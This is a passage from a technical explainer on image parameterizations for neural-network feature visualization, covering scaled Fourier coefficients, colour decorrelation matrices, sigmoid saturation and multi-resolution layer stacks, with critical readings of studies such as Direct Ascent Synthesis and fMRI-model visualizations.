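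The factor $\sqrt{wh}$ is needed because the inverse transform in these libraries divides by the number of pixels, $wh$, whereas a length-preserving transform would divide by $\sqrt{wh}$. Without it, each Adam step would change a $224 \times 224$ image 224 times less, and the picture would stay almost uniformly grey.

The division by 4 is not explained in the code. Under Adam, it has the same effect as quartering both the learning rate and the initial noise. Under plain gradient ascent, it effectively divides the learning rate by 16, because the scale enters each step twice.

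A half-spectrum with 113 columns could belong to an image 224 or 225 pixels wide, so the inverse transform must be given the intended width. The code by ryanholbrook does not pass this width. For odd widths, it instead stores one extra column of coefficients, produces an image one pixel too wide and cuts off the surplus.

### The scale on a 224-pixel image

The lowest non-zero frequency on this grid is 1/224, and the highest along an axis is 1/2. With a decay power of 1, the corresponding full scales are $224\times224=50{,}176$ and $2\times224=448$. These give the same ratios between coarse and fine steps as before, 112 under Adam and 12,544 under plain gradient ascent. For the finest diagonal wave, the ratios are about 158 and 25,088.

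The constants also determine how quickly detail can appear. At a learning rate of 0.05, Adam moves a variable by about 0.05 per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. The table tracks the real part of one coefficient and the resulting amplitude of its wave before colour mixing and squashing.

| Cycles across the image | $1/f$ | Amplitude after 1 step | After 500 steps | After 2,560 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
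| 1 | 224 | 0.025 | 12.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 0.0025 | 1.25 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.00025 | 0.125 | 0.64 |

The squashing function turns 0 into mid-grey and 2 into 88% of full brightness, so the larger amplitudes in the table far exceed the usable range. Ignoring colour mixing, the wave with 100 cycles can shift a mid-grey pixel by about 8 levels out of 255 after 500 steps and by about 39 after 2,560. Scaled coefficients therefore allow plenty of fine detail in a long run.

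### The 2017 recipe

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, on Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours. At every step they applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
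4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

On a 224-pixel image, a 16-pixel shift moves a wave of 100 cycles through just over seven full periods, but moves a wave of one cycle by only 26 degrees of phase. The gradient of the fine wave therefore changes sign from step to step, while that of the coarse wave hardly changes. Scaling and rotation add shifts that vary across the image. A 5% enlargement about the centre moves the middle of each side by nearly 6 pixels, and a 5-degree rotation moves each corner by about 14 pixels.

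Other settings also work. By default, ryanholbrook's code runs 500 steps on a 150-pixel image, also using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. It applies milder transformations, with shifts of up to 8 pixels, rotations of up to one degree, and enlargements of up to 10%.

### Decay power

The decay power controls the balance between coarse and fine waves in each step. The next table shows the share of a step's energy, excluding average brightness, that goes into the coarsest waves (one cycle along one axis and none along the other) and into fine waves (periods shorter than four pixels). It assumes a 224-pixel image and an Adam step that moves every coefficient by the same amount.

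| Decay power | Coarsest scale ÷ finest scale along an axis | Energy in one-cycle waves | Energy in periods under four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 80% |
| 1 | 112 | 12% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 1,185 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 66% | 0.01% |

A decay power of 0 leaves the coefficients unscaled, so most of each step goes into speckle. At 2, most of each step goes into about four very broad waves, which produce soft clouds of colour, and edges appear late or never. The default of 1 gives the finest band about a seventh of the energy, as in a photograph. Under plain gradient ascent, the scale applies twice, so a decay power of 1 gives the balance in the last row if the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies.

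Changing the decay power also changes the overall contrast. All frequencies on the grid are below 1 cycle per pixel, so a higher power increases every scale factor. At the highest frequency along an axis, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 increases the scale factor from 2 to 4, before multiplying by $\sqrt{wh}$. With everything else at its default, the same change raises the standard deviation of the starting image before squashing from about 0.02 to nearly 2. Adam's steps grow in a similar way. A fair comparison of decay powers therefore requires rescaling the coefficients to keep total contrast the same.

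Settings with the same name can also behave differently. A function in the PyTorch forum thread *How can I create this tensor in PyTorch without using Numpy?* applies `decay_power` to the squared frequency, so its default of 0.75 makes the scale fall as $1/f^{1.5}$, which is steeper than the $1/f$ given by Lucid's value of 1. The function also applies the floor after raising to the power, so the floor affects more than average brightness. On a 224-pixel image, all waves up to about five cycles share one scale. Copying the value 0.75 into Lucid's formula would give a much flatter spectrum.

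### Noise, learning rate and number of steps

With the defaults, the initial noise is almost invisible. Its standard deviation is about 0.02 before squashing, or roughly one level out of 255 in the finished image. Adam's first step changes each variable by 0.05, five times the initial noise in each coefficient. The noise still matters because it makes the first gradients differ between runs, so patterns can form in different places.

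If the noise is much larger, the optimizer has to remove it. At a standard deviation of 1, the starting image is a high-contrast field of clouds, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 needs about 20 steps in a consistent direction to remove a typical coefficient. Where gradients keep changing sign, part of the clouds can remain in the final image and look like a pattern the network responds to. *Feature visualisation More!*, which works with the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, starts from noise of 0.1, which is ten times Lucent's default but only two Adam steps.

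Noise also causes problems when someone switches between parameterizations. In ryanholbrook's code, turning the Fourier option off replaces the faint starting image with a much noisier one, whose pixel variables are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Lucent uses a standard deviation of 0.01 for both Fourier and pixel variables, but the two starting images still have different spectra.

Under Adam, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps limits how far a variable can move, so the two are best considered together. The product is 128 for the 2017 recipe and 25 for ryanholbrook's defaults. If the product is too small, the image is pale and contains only coarse structure. For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can give a one-cycle wave on a 224-pixel image an amplitude of only 0.05.

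However, a long run at a small learning rate is not equivalent to a short run at a large one. At a learning rate of 0.5, the one-cycle wave changes by 0.25 per step, and several coarse waves together can push whole regions towards the limits of the colour range within a few steps. The squashing function is almost flat there, so little gradient passes back through those pixels. This typically leaves patches of saturated colour that are hard to correct in later steps.

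Running too many optimization steps brings back high-frequency detail. Saving the image at several points during a run shows whether the later steps add structure or only texture. Even with good settings, the method produces poorer images on deeper models, which motivated the later approach of fixing the magnitudes and optimizing only the phase.

### Image size and wrap-around

Since $f$ is in cycles per pixel, a wave with a period of ten pixels has the same $1/f$ at any canvas size. Doubling the width and height from 224 to 448 pixels halves the amplitude that one Adam step adds to each such wave, but the same frequency band then contains four times as many waves, so the step adds about as much contrast in that band as before. With a decay power of 1, the same learning rate therefore works for both sizes, and the contrast of the starting image rises by only about 7%. With a decay power of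 2, the starting contrast doubles.

A larger canvas mainly adds coarser waves and room for more copies of a pattern. A canvas smaller than the region a unit responds to cuts the pattern off, and no choice of scale can restore the missing part.

The borders come from the Fourier basis itself. Every wave completes a whole number of cycles across the image, so each continues smoothly from the right edge to the left, and from the bottom edge to the top. Pixels 0 and 223 of a row are therefore neighbours in this parameterization. Under plain gradient ascent, a gradient at pixel 0 alone changes pixels 1 and 223 by exactly the same amount, before colour mixing and squashing.

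A strong pattern at one edge of the image can therefore produce an unwanted glow at the opposite edge. The network does not treat the two edges as neighbours, so the glow is not evidence of what the unit responds to. An image that should be dark on the left and light on the right also needs a sharp jump at the seam where these edges meet, and the high-frequency waves that form the jump develop slowly.

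The simplest remedy for the link between opposite edges is to optimize a larger canvas than needed and discard the margin. ryanholbrook's code has an option, off by default, to crop 25 pixels from each side. Padding, as in the 2017 recipe, deals with the empty areas that shifting or rotating the image leaves at its edges. It does not remove the link, which is in the Fourier variables.

### A parameterization that takes the magnitude

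A small difference in code can produce a different parameterization. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used feature visualization to study the human brain. They ran film clips through Inception V3, an image classifier, and collected about 78,000 activation values per frame from 21 of its layers. They then trained a linear model to predict brain activity in people who had watched the same clips in an fMRI scanner, with a separate prediction for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan. They used the predicted response of a voxel or a whole brain region as the objective for optimizing a new image.

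The researchers optimized Fourier coefficients with Adam for 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. At each step they cropped the image to 500×500 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, rescaled it by up to 5% and cropped it again. They then shrank it to the 299×299 pixels that Inception V3 takes as input.

They showed the finished images to people in the scanner. For both subjects in the main test, four of five target regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one subject and in one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three of the five regions. These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but little evidence about whether the Fourier variables helped, because the study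 did not test images optimized as pixels.

Shinkle and Lescroart's implementation differs from Lucid's after the inverse transform. Lucid's half-spectrum always gives real values, which may be negative, and the squashing function maps them to valid colours. Shinkle and Lescroart instead take the magnitude of each value, which turns every negative value positive. For example, if the inverse transform gives the row 1, 0, −1, 0, which is a single smooth cycle, the magnitudes are 1, 0, 1, 0. The coarse wave in the variables becomes an average brightness plus the finest alternation that four pixels can hold in the image.

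The effect depends on the starting image. Adding the same wave to a brightness of 2 gives the row 3, 2, 1, 2, and taking the magnitude changes nothing. For whole brain regions, the researchers started from a uniform grey with a pixel value of 140, so taking the magnitude has no effect until some pixel would fall below zero. For single voxels, they started from black with a little noise because this separated the emerging pattern more clearly from the background. With this start, taking the magnitude affects the image from the first steps. They also decorrelated the colours for single voxels, and they note that the effect of both changes on real brain responses is untested.

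The paper describes the Fourier domain as favouring smooth patterns but mentions no frequency scale. Unscaled coefficients do not reliably suppress fine detail under either Adam or plain gradient ascent. Unless the code contains a scale that the paper leaves out, the smoothness of the published images must therefore come mostly from something else, perhaps the random crops and rotations.

### Style transfer without VGG

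Style transfer gave early evidence that scaled Fourier variables can matter a great deal. It renders the content of one image in the style of another, such as a photograph in the style of a painting. It does this by optimizing a third image so that some of the activations it produces match those of the photograph, while the correlations between channels match those of the painting. By 2018 nearly everyone used VGG networks for this, because attempts with other architectures consistently gave poor results.

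In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and colleagues list two existing explanations. VGG is large and may retain information that other classifiers discard, and it may lose less spatial detail because it shrinks the image less aggressively. They also suspect that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks make the image hard to optimize. If so, a better parameterization might help without any change to the network.

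Lucid's notebook for the GoogLeNet experiment takes content from a 512-pixel photograph of Big Ben and style from Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The content objective compares activations position by position in one layer. The style objective uses five layers and compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels is active together, regardless of position. Each run takes 512 steps.

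The notebook produces a convincing transfer with scaled Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colours and random transformations. With pixel variables and the same transformations, the result is clearly worse, although it still has features of both source images. A third run uses pixel variables without transformations, and an enlarged detail of the result shows checkerboard patterns.

The comparison is visual, with no quality scores, and the notebook shows only one pair of images. The notebook turns on the Fourier and colour changes together, so their effects cannot be separated. No run uses Fourier variables without transformations. The experiment shows that changing the parameterization can turn a poor result into a usable one with the same network and objective. Checkerboards may not be the reason for the poor result, since the scaling slows all fine detail.

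Later work proposed other reasons for VGG's advantage. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) found that a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave visibly better transfers than an ordinary one. He suggested that VGG is less able than other networks to pick up the fragile features that adversarial examples exploit. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) attributed ResNet's poorer results to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They argued that these connections concentrate activation in a few strong peaks, which then dominate the style objective. Smoothing the activations with a softmax function improved the results even in networks with random weights.

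The finding on random weights counts against fragile learned features as a full explanation, since an untrained network has learned no features. Residual connections cannot be the full explanation either, because GoogLeNet has none and still gave poor results with pixel variables. Different networks may well fail for different reasons. As remedies, Nakano changed how the network was trained, Wang and colleagues changed the activations that enter the objective, and Mordvintsev and colleagues changed only the variables that describe the image.

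## Removing the correlation between colour channels

The Fourier transform handles each colour channel separately, so the red coefficients depend only on the pixels' red values. Suppose a striped shadow gives every row of a 4×4 photograph the red values 1, 0, −1, 0. The red coefficient of the one-cycle wave is then 8. The shadow darkens green and blue in the same places, so their coefficients for that wave are also close to 8. Over many photographs, the red, green and blue strengths of the same wave rise and fall together.

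As *Feature Visualization* explains, a correlation that is the same at every position acts as a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into a separate multiplication at each frequency. The image's covariance matrix therefore splits into one 3×3 block per frequency that relates the three colours at that frequency. Removing the correlation within each block requires a second change of variables.

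The channels mainly have brightness in common. *Dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression* (Wronski, 2020) splits two photographs into a luminance channel and two colour channels, and both photographs are recognizable from luminance alone.

### Measuring and factoring the covariance

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the mean colour $\mu$ over all pixels $p_1,\dots,p_N$ of the training images.
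2. Compute the 3×3 covariance matrix $\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top}$.
3. Find a matrix $M$ with $MM^{\top}=\Sigma$.
4. Optimize three new variables $u$ in place of red, green and blue, and compute $z=Mu$.
5. Apply a sigmoid to each channel of $z$ to bring it into the range from 0 to 1.

With uncorrelated, unit-variance variables, $z$ then has the same colour covariance as the photographs.

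A commenter in Chebykin (2020), *How to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, suggests averaging the covariance matrices of equal-sized batches when the dataset is large. This works if the mean of the whole dataset is subtracted from every batch. Subtracting each photograph's own mean instead leaves out the differences between photographs, such as those between bright and dark scenes.

The program can mix the colours before or after the inverse Fourier transform, because the transform is linear and treats all three channels alike. With both changes of variables and plain gradient ascent, the step at frequency $f$, before the sigmoid, is

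$$\widehat{\Delta z}(f)=\eta\,s(f)^2\,\Sigma\,\hat g(f)$$

where $\hat g(f)$ now holds three numbers, one per channel. Using one $\Sigma$ for every frequency assumes that the colours are related in the same way in coarse and fine detail.

### Lucid's colour matrix

Lucid does not measure the covariance when it runs. It contains a fixed matrix based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ryanholbrook and a PyTorch port of Lucid that is also called *Feature Visualization* both reproduce it. The three columns of $M$, each listed in the order red, green, blue, are

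$$m_1=(0.26,\,0.27,\,0.27),\qquad m_2=(0.09,\,0,\,-0.09),\qquad m_3=(0.02,\,-0.05,\,0.03)$$

Each column of the matrix gives the colour change that one variable produces. The columns are almost perpendicular, so the length of each one acts like the scale of a Fourier coefficient. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the image step by this length twice, and Adam multiplies it once. The last two columns of the table assume that the gradient is equally strong in all three directions.

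| Effect of raising the variable | Column length | Share of variance | Speed relative to brightness, plain ascent | Speed relative to brightness, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels rise together | 0.462 | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| Red rises and blue falls | 0.127 | 7% | 1/13 | 1/3.6 |
| Green falls, red and blue rise | 0.062 | 2% | 1/56 | 1/7.5 |

The first variable is brightness, the second runs from blue to orange, and the third runs from green to magenta. They roughly match the opponent axes of human colour vision, which in the Lab colour space are luminance, red–green and blue–yellow, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan. Ruderman and colleagues found similar axes in the responses of the eye's cones, with the same ranking by variance. The ratios for the third variable are approximate because Lucid's constant has only two decimal places and the entries in that column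 are small.

Multiplying out $MM^{\top}$ gives correlations of 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. A Fourier transform across the three channels would not remove these correlations, because it works only when every pair of channels is related in the same way. The program therefore has to measure the correlations and build a matrix from them.

The effects of colour and frequency multiply, so fine colour speckle develops most slowly. On a 224-pixel canvas, the finest horizontal wave in the green–magenta direction moves about 840 times more slowly than the coarsest brightness wave under Adam, and about 700,000 times more slowly under plain gradient ascent.

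Before using the matrix, the code divides it by the length of its longest column. Chebykin and the commenter could not explain this step. The division leaves the ratios between the columns unchanged and gives the brightness column a length of 1. Under Adam, it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate and the initial noise by about 2.2. After the division, raising the brightness variable by 1 raises each channel by only 0.56 to 0.58 before the sigmoid, so grey patterns develop more slowly with the colour matrix than in RGB at the same learning rate.

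If the columns of $M$ are perpendicular but all have unit length, the matrix only rotates the colour space, so $MM^{\top}$ is the identity and plain gradient ascent produces the same images as it does with RGB variables. This happens in the CIFAR-10 tutorial *Feature visualisation More!*, which takes its colour axes from principal component analysis, a method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, but does not scale them. The tutorial's code also passes the covariance matrix to a routine meant to take the pixels.

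In Lucent, the main image function applies the colour matrix by default. The lower-level function `to_valid_rgb` applies it only when requested, so custom code that calls this function directly can easily leave the colours correlated.

### Cholesky factor or SVD square root

Olah and colleagues write that they used a Cholesky decomposition, which factors $\Sigma$ into a triangular matrix and its transpose. But the matrix in Lucid's code is not triangular and is named `color_correlation_svd_sqrt`. Chebykin asked about the mismatch on Stack Overflow.

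The name refers to the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a covariance matrix as $\Sigma=USU^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the variance along each. The user ProGamerGov showed in reply that multiplying $U$ by the square root of $S$ gives a matrix of the same kind as Lucid's. Chebykin multiplied out Lucid's matrix and obtained the covariance he had measured, up to a constant factor, so despite its name the constant is a square root of the covariance, not of the correlation.

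From the same covariance, the Cholesky factor is about

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.28&0&0\\0.25&0.11&0\\0.23&0.13&0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The first variable raises all three channels, the second raises green and blue, and the third raises blue alone. These roles depend on the order of the channels. If blue came first and red last, the third variable would raise red alone.

Under plain gradient ascent, the choice makes no difference. Any two square factors of the same $\Sigma$ differ only by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so $L=MQ$ and

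$$\eta\,LL^{\top}g=\eta\,MQQ^{\top}M^{\top}g=\eta\,\Sigma g$$

Adam's first step is approximately $\eta M\,\operatorname{sign}(M^{\top}g)$, in which $Q$ does not cancel out. The next table compares the steps for a gradient of $(0,0,1)$, where adding blue increases the objective and changing red or green has no effect. Each entry gives the change in red, green and blue, divided by the largest of the three. The last row is the symmetric square root $US^{1/2}U^{\top}$, which Chebykin used in his own code.

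| Colour variables | Plain ascent | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Lucid's matrix | 0.77, 0.87, 1 | 0.49, 0.56, 1 |
| Cholesky factor | 0.77, 0.87, 1 | 0.58, 0.77, 1 |
| Symmetric square root | 0.77, 0.87, 1 | 0.97, 1, 1 |

Under plain ascent, all three factors turn a gradient towards blue into a slightly bluish grey step. Under Adam, the step is clearly blue with Lucid's matrix but almost perfectly grey with the symmetric root. Chebykin thought the extra $U^{\top}$ in his version was probably irrelevant, which is true for plain ascent but not for Adam.

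One gradient cannot show which factor gives better pictures. Lucid's choice has an advantage in principle, because Adam keeps separate running averages for brightness and each colour axis, so it slows a colour axis whose gradient keeps changing sign without slowing brightness. With the Cholesky factor, every variable mixes brightness with colour.

### The sigmoid and its flat ends

The sigmoid maps any real number to a valid channel value:

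$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dx}{dz}=x(1-x)$$

A $z$ of 0 gives mid-grey, where the slope is 0.25. The slope falls to 0.09 at a channel value of 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999, and it falls in the same way towards black. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by this slope, so a channel at 0.99 passes back 4% as much gradient as one at mid-grey.

If each pixel had its own variables and the program used plain ascent, the slope would multiply the step twice, and a channel at 0.99 would move about 640 times more slowly than one at mid-grey. Scaled Fourier variables reduce this problem. Every wave covers the whole image, so the gradient from mid-grey regions can still change a wave that also passes through a white region. But the white region has little influence on that change, so correcting it may take many steps.

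The sigmoid acts on each channel separately, so a vivid colour can become stuck as easily as white or black. In pure magenta, red and blue are close to 1 and green is close to 0, so the sigmoid's slope is small for all three. Clipping the values to the valid range would be worse, since a clipped channel passes back no gradient.

The sigmoid also makes the decorrelation approximate. The covariance is computed from finished pixel values, but the program applies $M$ before the sigmoid. Near mid-grey, the curve is almost straight and only reduces contrast. Towards black and white, it compresses colour differences, so the colours of a high-contrast image don't have exactly the covariance $\Sigma$.

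Starting from a photograph requires inverting the operations in reverse order: the inverse sigmoid $\log(x/(1-x))$, then $M^{-1}$, then the forward Fourier transform, then division by the frequency scale. The inverse sigmoid is infinite at 0 and 1, so pixel values need a small margin at both ends. The PyTorch port skips the inverse sigmoid and instead subtracts the ImageNet mean and divides by the standard deviation. The sigmoid then maps black to about 0.11 to 0.14 and white to about 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the channel, so the run starts from a faded version of the photograph.

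### Recognizing colour noise

Suppose the gradients of the three colour channels are independent noise of equal strength. In RGB variables, one third of each step's energy goes into brightness and two thirds into colour. With Lucid's matrix, colour's share falls to about 0.6% under plain gradient ascent and about 9% in Adam's first step. The 9% matches colour's share in the ImageNet covariance.

Too much colour typically produces a rainbow-like pattern of saturated patches, with pink next to green or orange next to blue, that have little to do with the outlines of any object. The patches are broad and soft with Fourier scaling, but shrink to coloured speckle when the pixels are optimized directly.

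If the finished image is much easier to read in greyscale, its colours are probably part of the problem. Another check is to compute the covariance of the image's pixels and compare the colour share of the variance with ImageNet's 9%. Neither check is conclusive, because some units do respond to particular colours. Repeating the run from several random starts helps, because a colour that matters to the unit should reappear with the same shapes, whereas colour noise tends to change from run to run.

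The evidence that the matrix improves finished images is mostly indirect. Olah and colleagues show the direction of steepest ascent before and after decorrelating the colours, but they show only pictures of single gradients, without measurements. Lucent's introductory tutorial produces grainy, high-frequency patterns after turning off the Fourier and colour options together. In the forum thread *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid*, the programmer behind the PyTorch port reports striking images of a burrito, a pizza and a pot pie after adding both options. Lucid's style-transfer comparison also changes both at once. None of these tests changes only the colour matrix, so they cannot show how much it contributes by itself.

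### Grey and coloured images for a model of the brain

A recent experiment on colour comes closer, although it does not isolate decorrelation either. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for TRIBE v2, a model that uses the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video network, to predict fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. They kept both networks fixed and optimized one still image, repeated to fill a 64-frame clip.

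They targeted seven visual regions: V1 to V4, which process increasingly complex patterns; MT, which responds to motion; FFA, which responds to faces; and PPA, which responds to scenes. The objective was the average predicted response in the target region minus the average in the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the energy of the Fourier coefficients. Each region had five runs of 3,000 steps from different random starts.

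For their main results, Bladon and Bent used greyscale images whose Fourier coefficients lay on a 64×64 grid. They padded the spectrum with zeros to make 256×256-pixel images, so before the sigmoid no horizontal or vertical wave had a period shorter than eight pixels. The patterns grew larger and more organized from V1 to V4. MT produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, FFA produced eyes, noses and mouths, and PPA produced straight parallel lines that did not clearly resemble a scene.

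The best face image had a predicted FFA response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing and −0.020 for random noise. For five of the seven regions, the image made for that region produced its strongest predicted response there. The image for V3 produced a stronger predicted response in V4, and the image for V2 produced a slightly stronger one in V1.

These are all predictions, since nobody viewed the images in a scanner. The researchers also replaced one of the five face images in the gallery with the clearest face they had obtained, although it did not have the highest activation. This makes the gallery weaker evidence for how reliably faces appear.

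In a matched run, the researchers optimized three colour channels. The predicted FFA response was 0.343, almost the same as in greyscale. A face was still visible under a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. Bladon and Bent argue that colour triples the number of variables and that the optimizer uses the extra ones to add adversarial texture, which raises the activation without making the image more face-like.

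The tint and texture fit this explanation, but the activations give it little support. Tripling the number of variables raised the response by only about 1%, and the response also varied between random starts. A more direct test would be to convert the finished colour image to greyscale, or blur it, and measure how much the predicted response falls.

It is also unclear whether the colour run used decorrelated variables. The main text defines the spectrum on decorrelated colour channels and says that only greyscale runs skip the colour matrix, but the appendix describes the colour run's channels as left independent. Either way, the experiment compares greyscale with three separately optimized channels, not colour runs with and without decorrelation. If the colour run used the matrix, the result suggests that slowing changes in colour does not always prevent colour noise over 3,000 steps. Without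 the matrix, such noise would be expected.

Greyscale removes all colour noise, but it also hides any real colour preference. The researchers list patches of colour among the features that V4 encodes, and a greyscale image cannot show them.

They also tried an objective that suppressed only V4 and MT, the two regions most strongly activated along with FFA. This reduced the MT response from 0.19 to 0.05, but it also reduced the FFA response from 0.339 to 0.289, so they kept the objective that subtracts the average over the rest of the cortex.

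In another experiment, the researchers limited fine detail at the start of the run by optimizing at 64 pixels, then 128 and finally 256, instead of starting at full resolution. The FFA selectivity ratio (the response of FFA divided by the average response of the other regions) rose from 3.59 to 13.33. The researchers attribute this to the optimizer settling on the overall structure before it can add fine texture.

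That gain is hard to interpret, because predicted responses can be negative and the average in the denominator can be close to zero. In the main greyscale run, which used only the 64×64 grid, the published responses of the six other regions average about 0.006, which gives a ratio of about 55. If the response of one of those regions had been 0.03 lower, the ratio would have been about 290. Bladon and Bent tried the three-stage schedule in greyscale and found no clear improvement over the 64×64 grid alone.

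## Building an image from several resolutions at once

A program can favour coarse structure without a Fourier transform. It keeps several images of different sizes, enlarges each to full size, adds them together and optimizes all of them at once. Each pixel controls a region of the result that ranges from a single point for the largest image to a large area for the smallest.

ImStack, a library by Jonathan Whitaker, adds four layers together by default to form an image. The smallest is 32×32 pixels, each further layer is twice as wide as the one before, and a sigmoid brings the sum into the valid colour range. If the run starts from noise, the library weakens the noise in the larger layers to avoid too much fine detail. The motivation, according to PyPI's *ImStack* page, is that changing one pixel barely affects an image, so optimizing pixels tends to be slow and noisy. Lucent offers a single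 layer of this kind, `lowres_tensor`, which a user can add to other layers.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, take the idea much further, with layers from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels. If $P_r$ is the layer of size $r\times r$ and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size, the image is

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r U_rP_r\Big)$$

When all the layers are zero, the image is mid-grey. Tanh is a stretched sigmoid, so it has the same flat ends near black and white.

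The objective comes from CLIP, a type of model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The program changes the image until its vector is close to that of a chosen text. Fort and Whitaker optimize for three CLIP models together, using 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2. At each step they shift the image by up to 56 pixels and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255.

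A 56-pixel shift is a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image, enough to change the phase of even a one-cycle wave by 90 degrees. If part of the gradient stays fixed to the network's grid, averaging over such shifts removes most of that part for waves of two or more cycles.

Fort and Whitaker also regard these augmentations as necessary. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, compares three images. Fully separating the effects of layers and augmentations would take four, one for each combination of the two being on or off.

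### How much faster do coarse patterns change?

The optimizer can change a broad pattern through almost every layer, but the finest detail only through the largest one. Layer size also matters because one variable in a layer of size $r$ covers about $(R/r)^2$ pixels of an image of size $R$. For a coarse wave, the gradients of those pixels largely agree, so the variable's gradient is about $(R/r)^2$ times that of a single pixel. A step in that variable then moves all of those pixels by the full amount.

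Under ideal interpolation, which reproduces every wave a layer can hold and adds no others, the contributions simply add up. A layer of size $r$ can hold waves with fewer than $r/2$ cycles along each axis. With every size from 1 to $R$ present, plain gradient ascent therefore multiplies the pixel gradient of a wave with $k$ cycles by

$$G(k)=\sum_{r=2k+1}^{R}\left(\frac Rr\right)^2\approx R^2\left(\frac1{2k}-\frac1R\right)$$

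For waves with frequencies well below the maximum, the second term is small and the gain falls roughly as one over frequency. For diagonal waves, $k$ is the larger of the horizontal and vertical cycle counts. The finest wave, with $R/2$ cycles, fits only in the full-size layer, where its gain is 1, as in pixel variables.

The table gives each wave's step relative to that of a one-cycle wave on a 224-pixel canvas. The Adam columns are for a gradient that is equally strong at all frequencies. For the layers, they also rely on the rough approximation that Adam divides each layer's gradient by its typical size.

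| Cycles | Layers that hold the wave | All layers, plain ascent | All layers, Adam | Fourier with $1/f$ scale, plain ascent | Fourier with $1/f$ scale, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 204 | 1/8.8 | 1/1.9 | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| 50 | 124 | 1/71 | 1/5.6 | 1/2,500 | 1/50 |
| 100 | 24 | 1/730 | 1/40 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

With plain gradient ascent, the full set of layers limits fine detail less than Fourier coefficients with a $1/f$ scale do. Its effect is closer to that of a $1/\sqrt f$ scale, which is equivalent to Szokalski and Modrzejewski's gradient filter. Adam weakens the effect further because it removes most of the advantage that small layers get from their larger gradients.

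The gain also depends on the layer sizes. If each layer is twice as wide as the one before, there are fewer large layers, and the gain under plain ascent falls roughly as $1/f^2$. For ImStack's default sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256, the gains in the four frequency bands are 85, 21, 5 and 1. Under Adam, which the PyPI page uses in its example, they are roughly 15, 7, 3 and 1. Under either optimizer, these four layers therefore behave much like Fourier coefficients with a $1/f$ scale, except that all waves below 16 cycles move at the same rate.

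These figures are approximate. Bilinear enlargement, a common choice, weakens waves near a layer's limit and adds some finer ones, so real layers let through more fine detail than the formula suggests. The calculation also leaves out the tanh function.

With 224 layers, each colour channel has about 3.8 million variables for 50,176 pixels, or 75 times as many. The extra variables do not rule out any image, because the full-size layer alone can produce all of them. They are unnecessary under plain gradient ascent, where the layers are equivalent to preconditioning a single image with $\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}$. The layers are mainly a simple way to build that filter with standard code. Their advantage over Fourier coefficients is that ordinary interpolation doesn't connect opposite edges of the image.

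### A natural spectrum from a random gradient

Fort and Whitaker measure the power spectrum of their images and find that power falls roughly as $1/f^2$ (a slope near −2 on logarithmic axes), as in Field's photographs. They present this as a sign that the method produces natural image statistics.

The gain calculated above suggests a simpler explanation, that the layers themselves produce the slope. If the gradient were white noise, with no information about any object, the layers would still turn it into steps whose amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$ and whose power falls as $1/f^2$. The slope would be close to −2 over the coarse part of the spectrum and steeper towards the finest detail. A real gradient isn't white noise, so this does not prove that the layers produced the measured slope. But we can't conclude from the slope alone that CLIP has learned the statistics of photographs, because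 a network with random weights might give much the same result, which would be easy to check by running the method on one.

### Does the classifier know how to draw?

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* argues more broadly that discriminative models, which classify or match images, contain substantial generative knowledge. On this view, CLIP already contains the information needed to generate an image, and a suitable parameterization makes it usable without further training.

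The layers favour smooth images, but they contain no information about what a dog or a castle looks like. If a recognizable castle appears after the program optimizes for the word "castle", its shape must come from the network.

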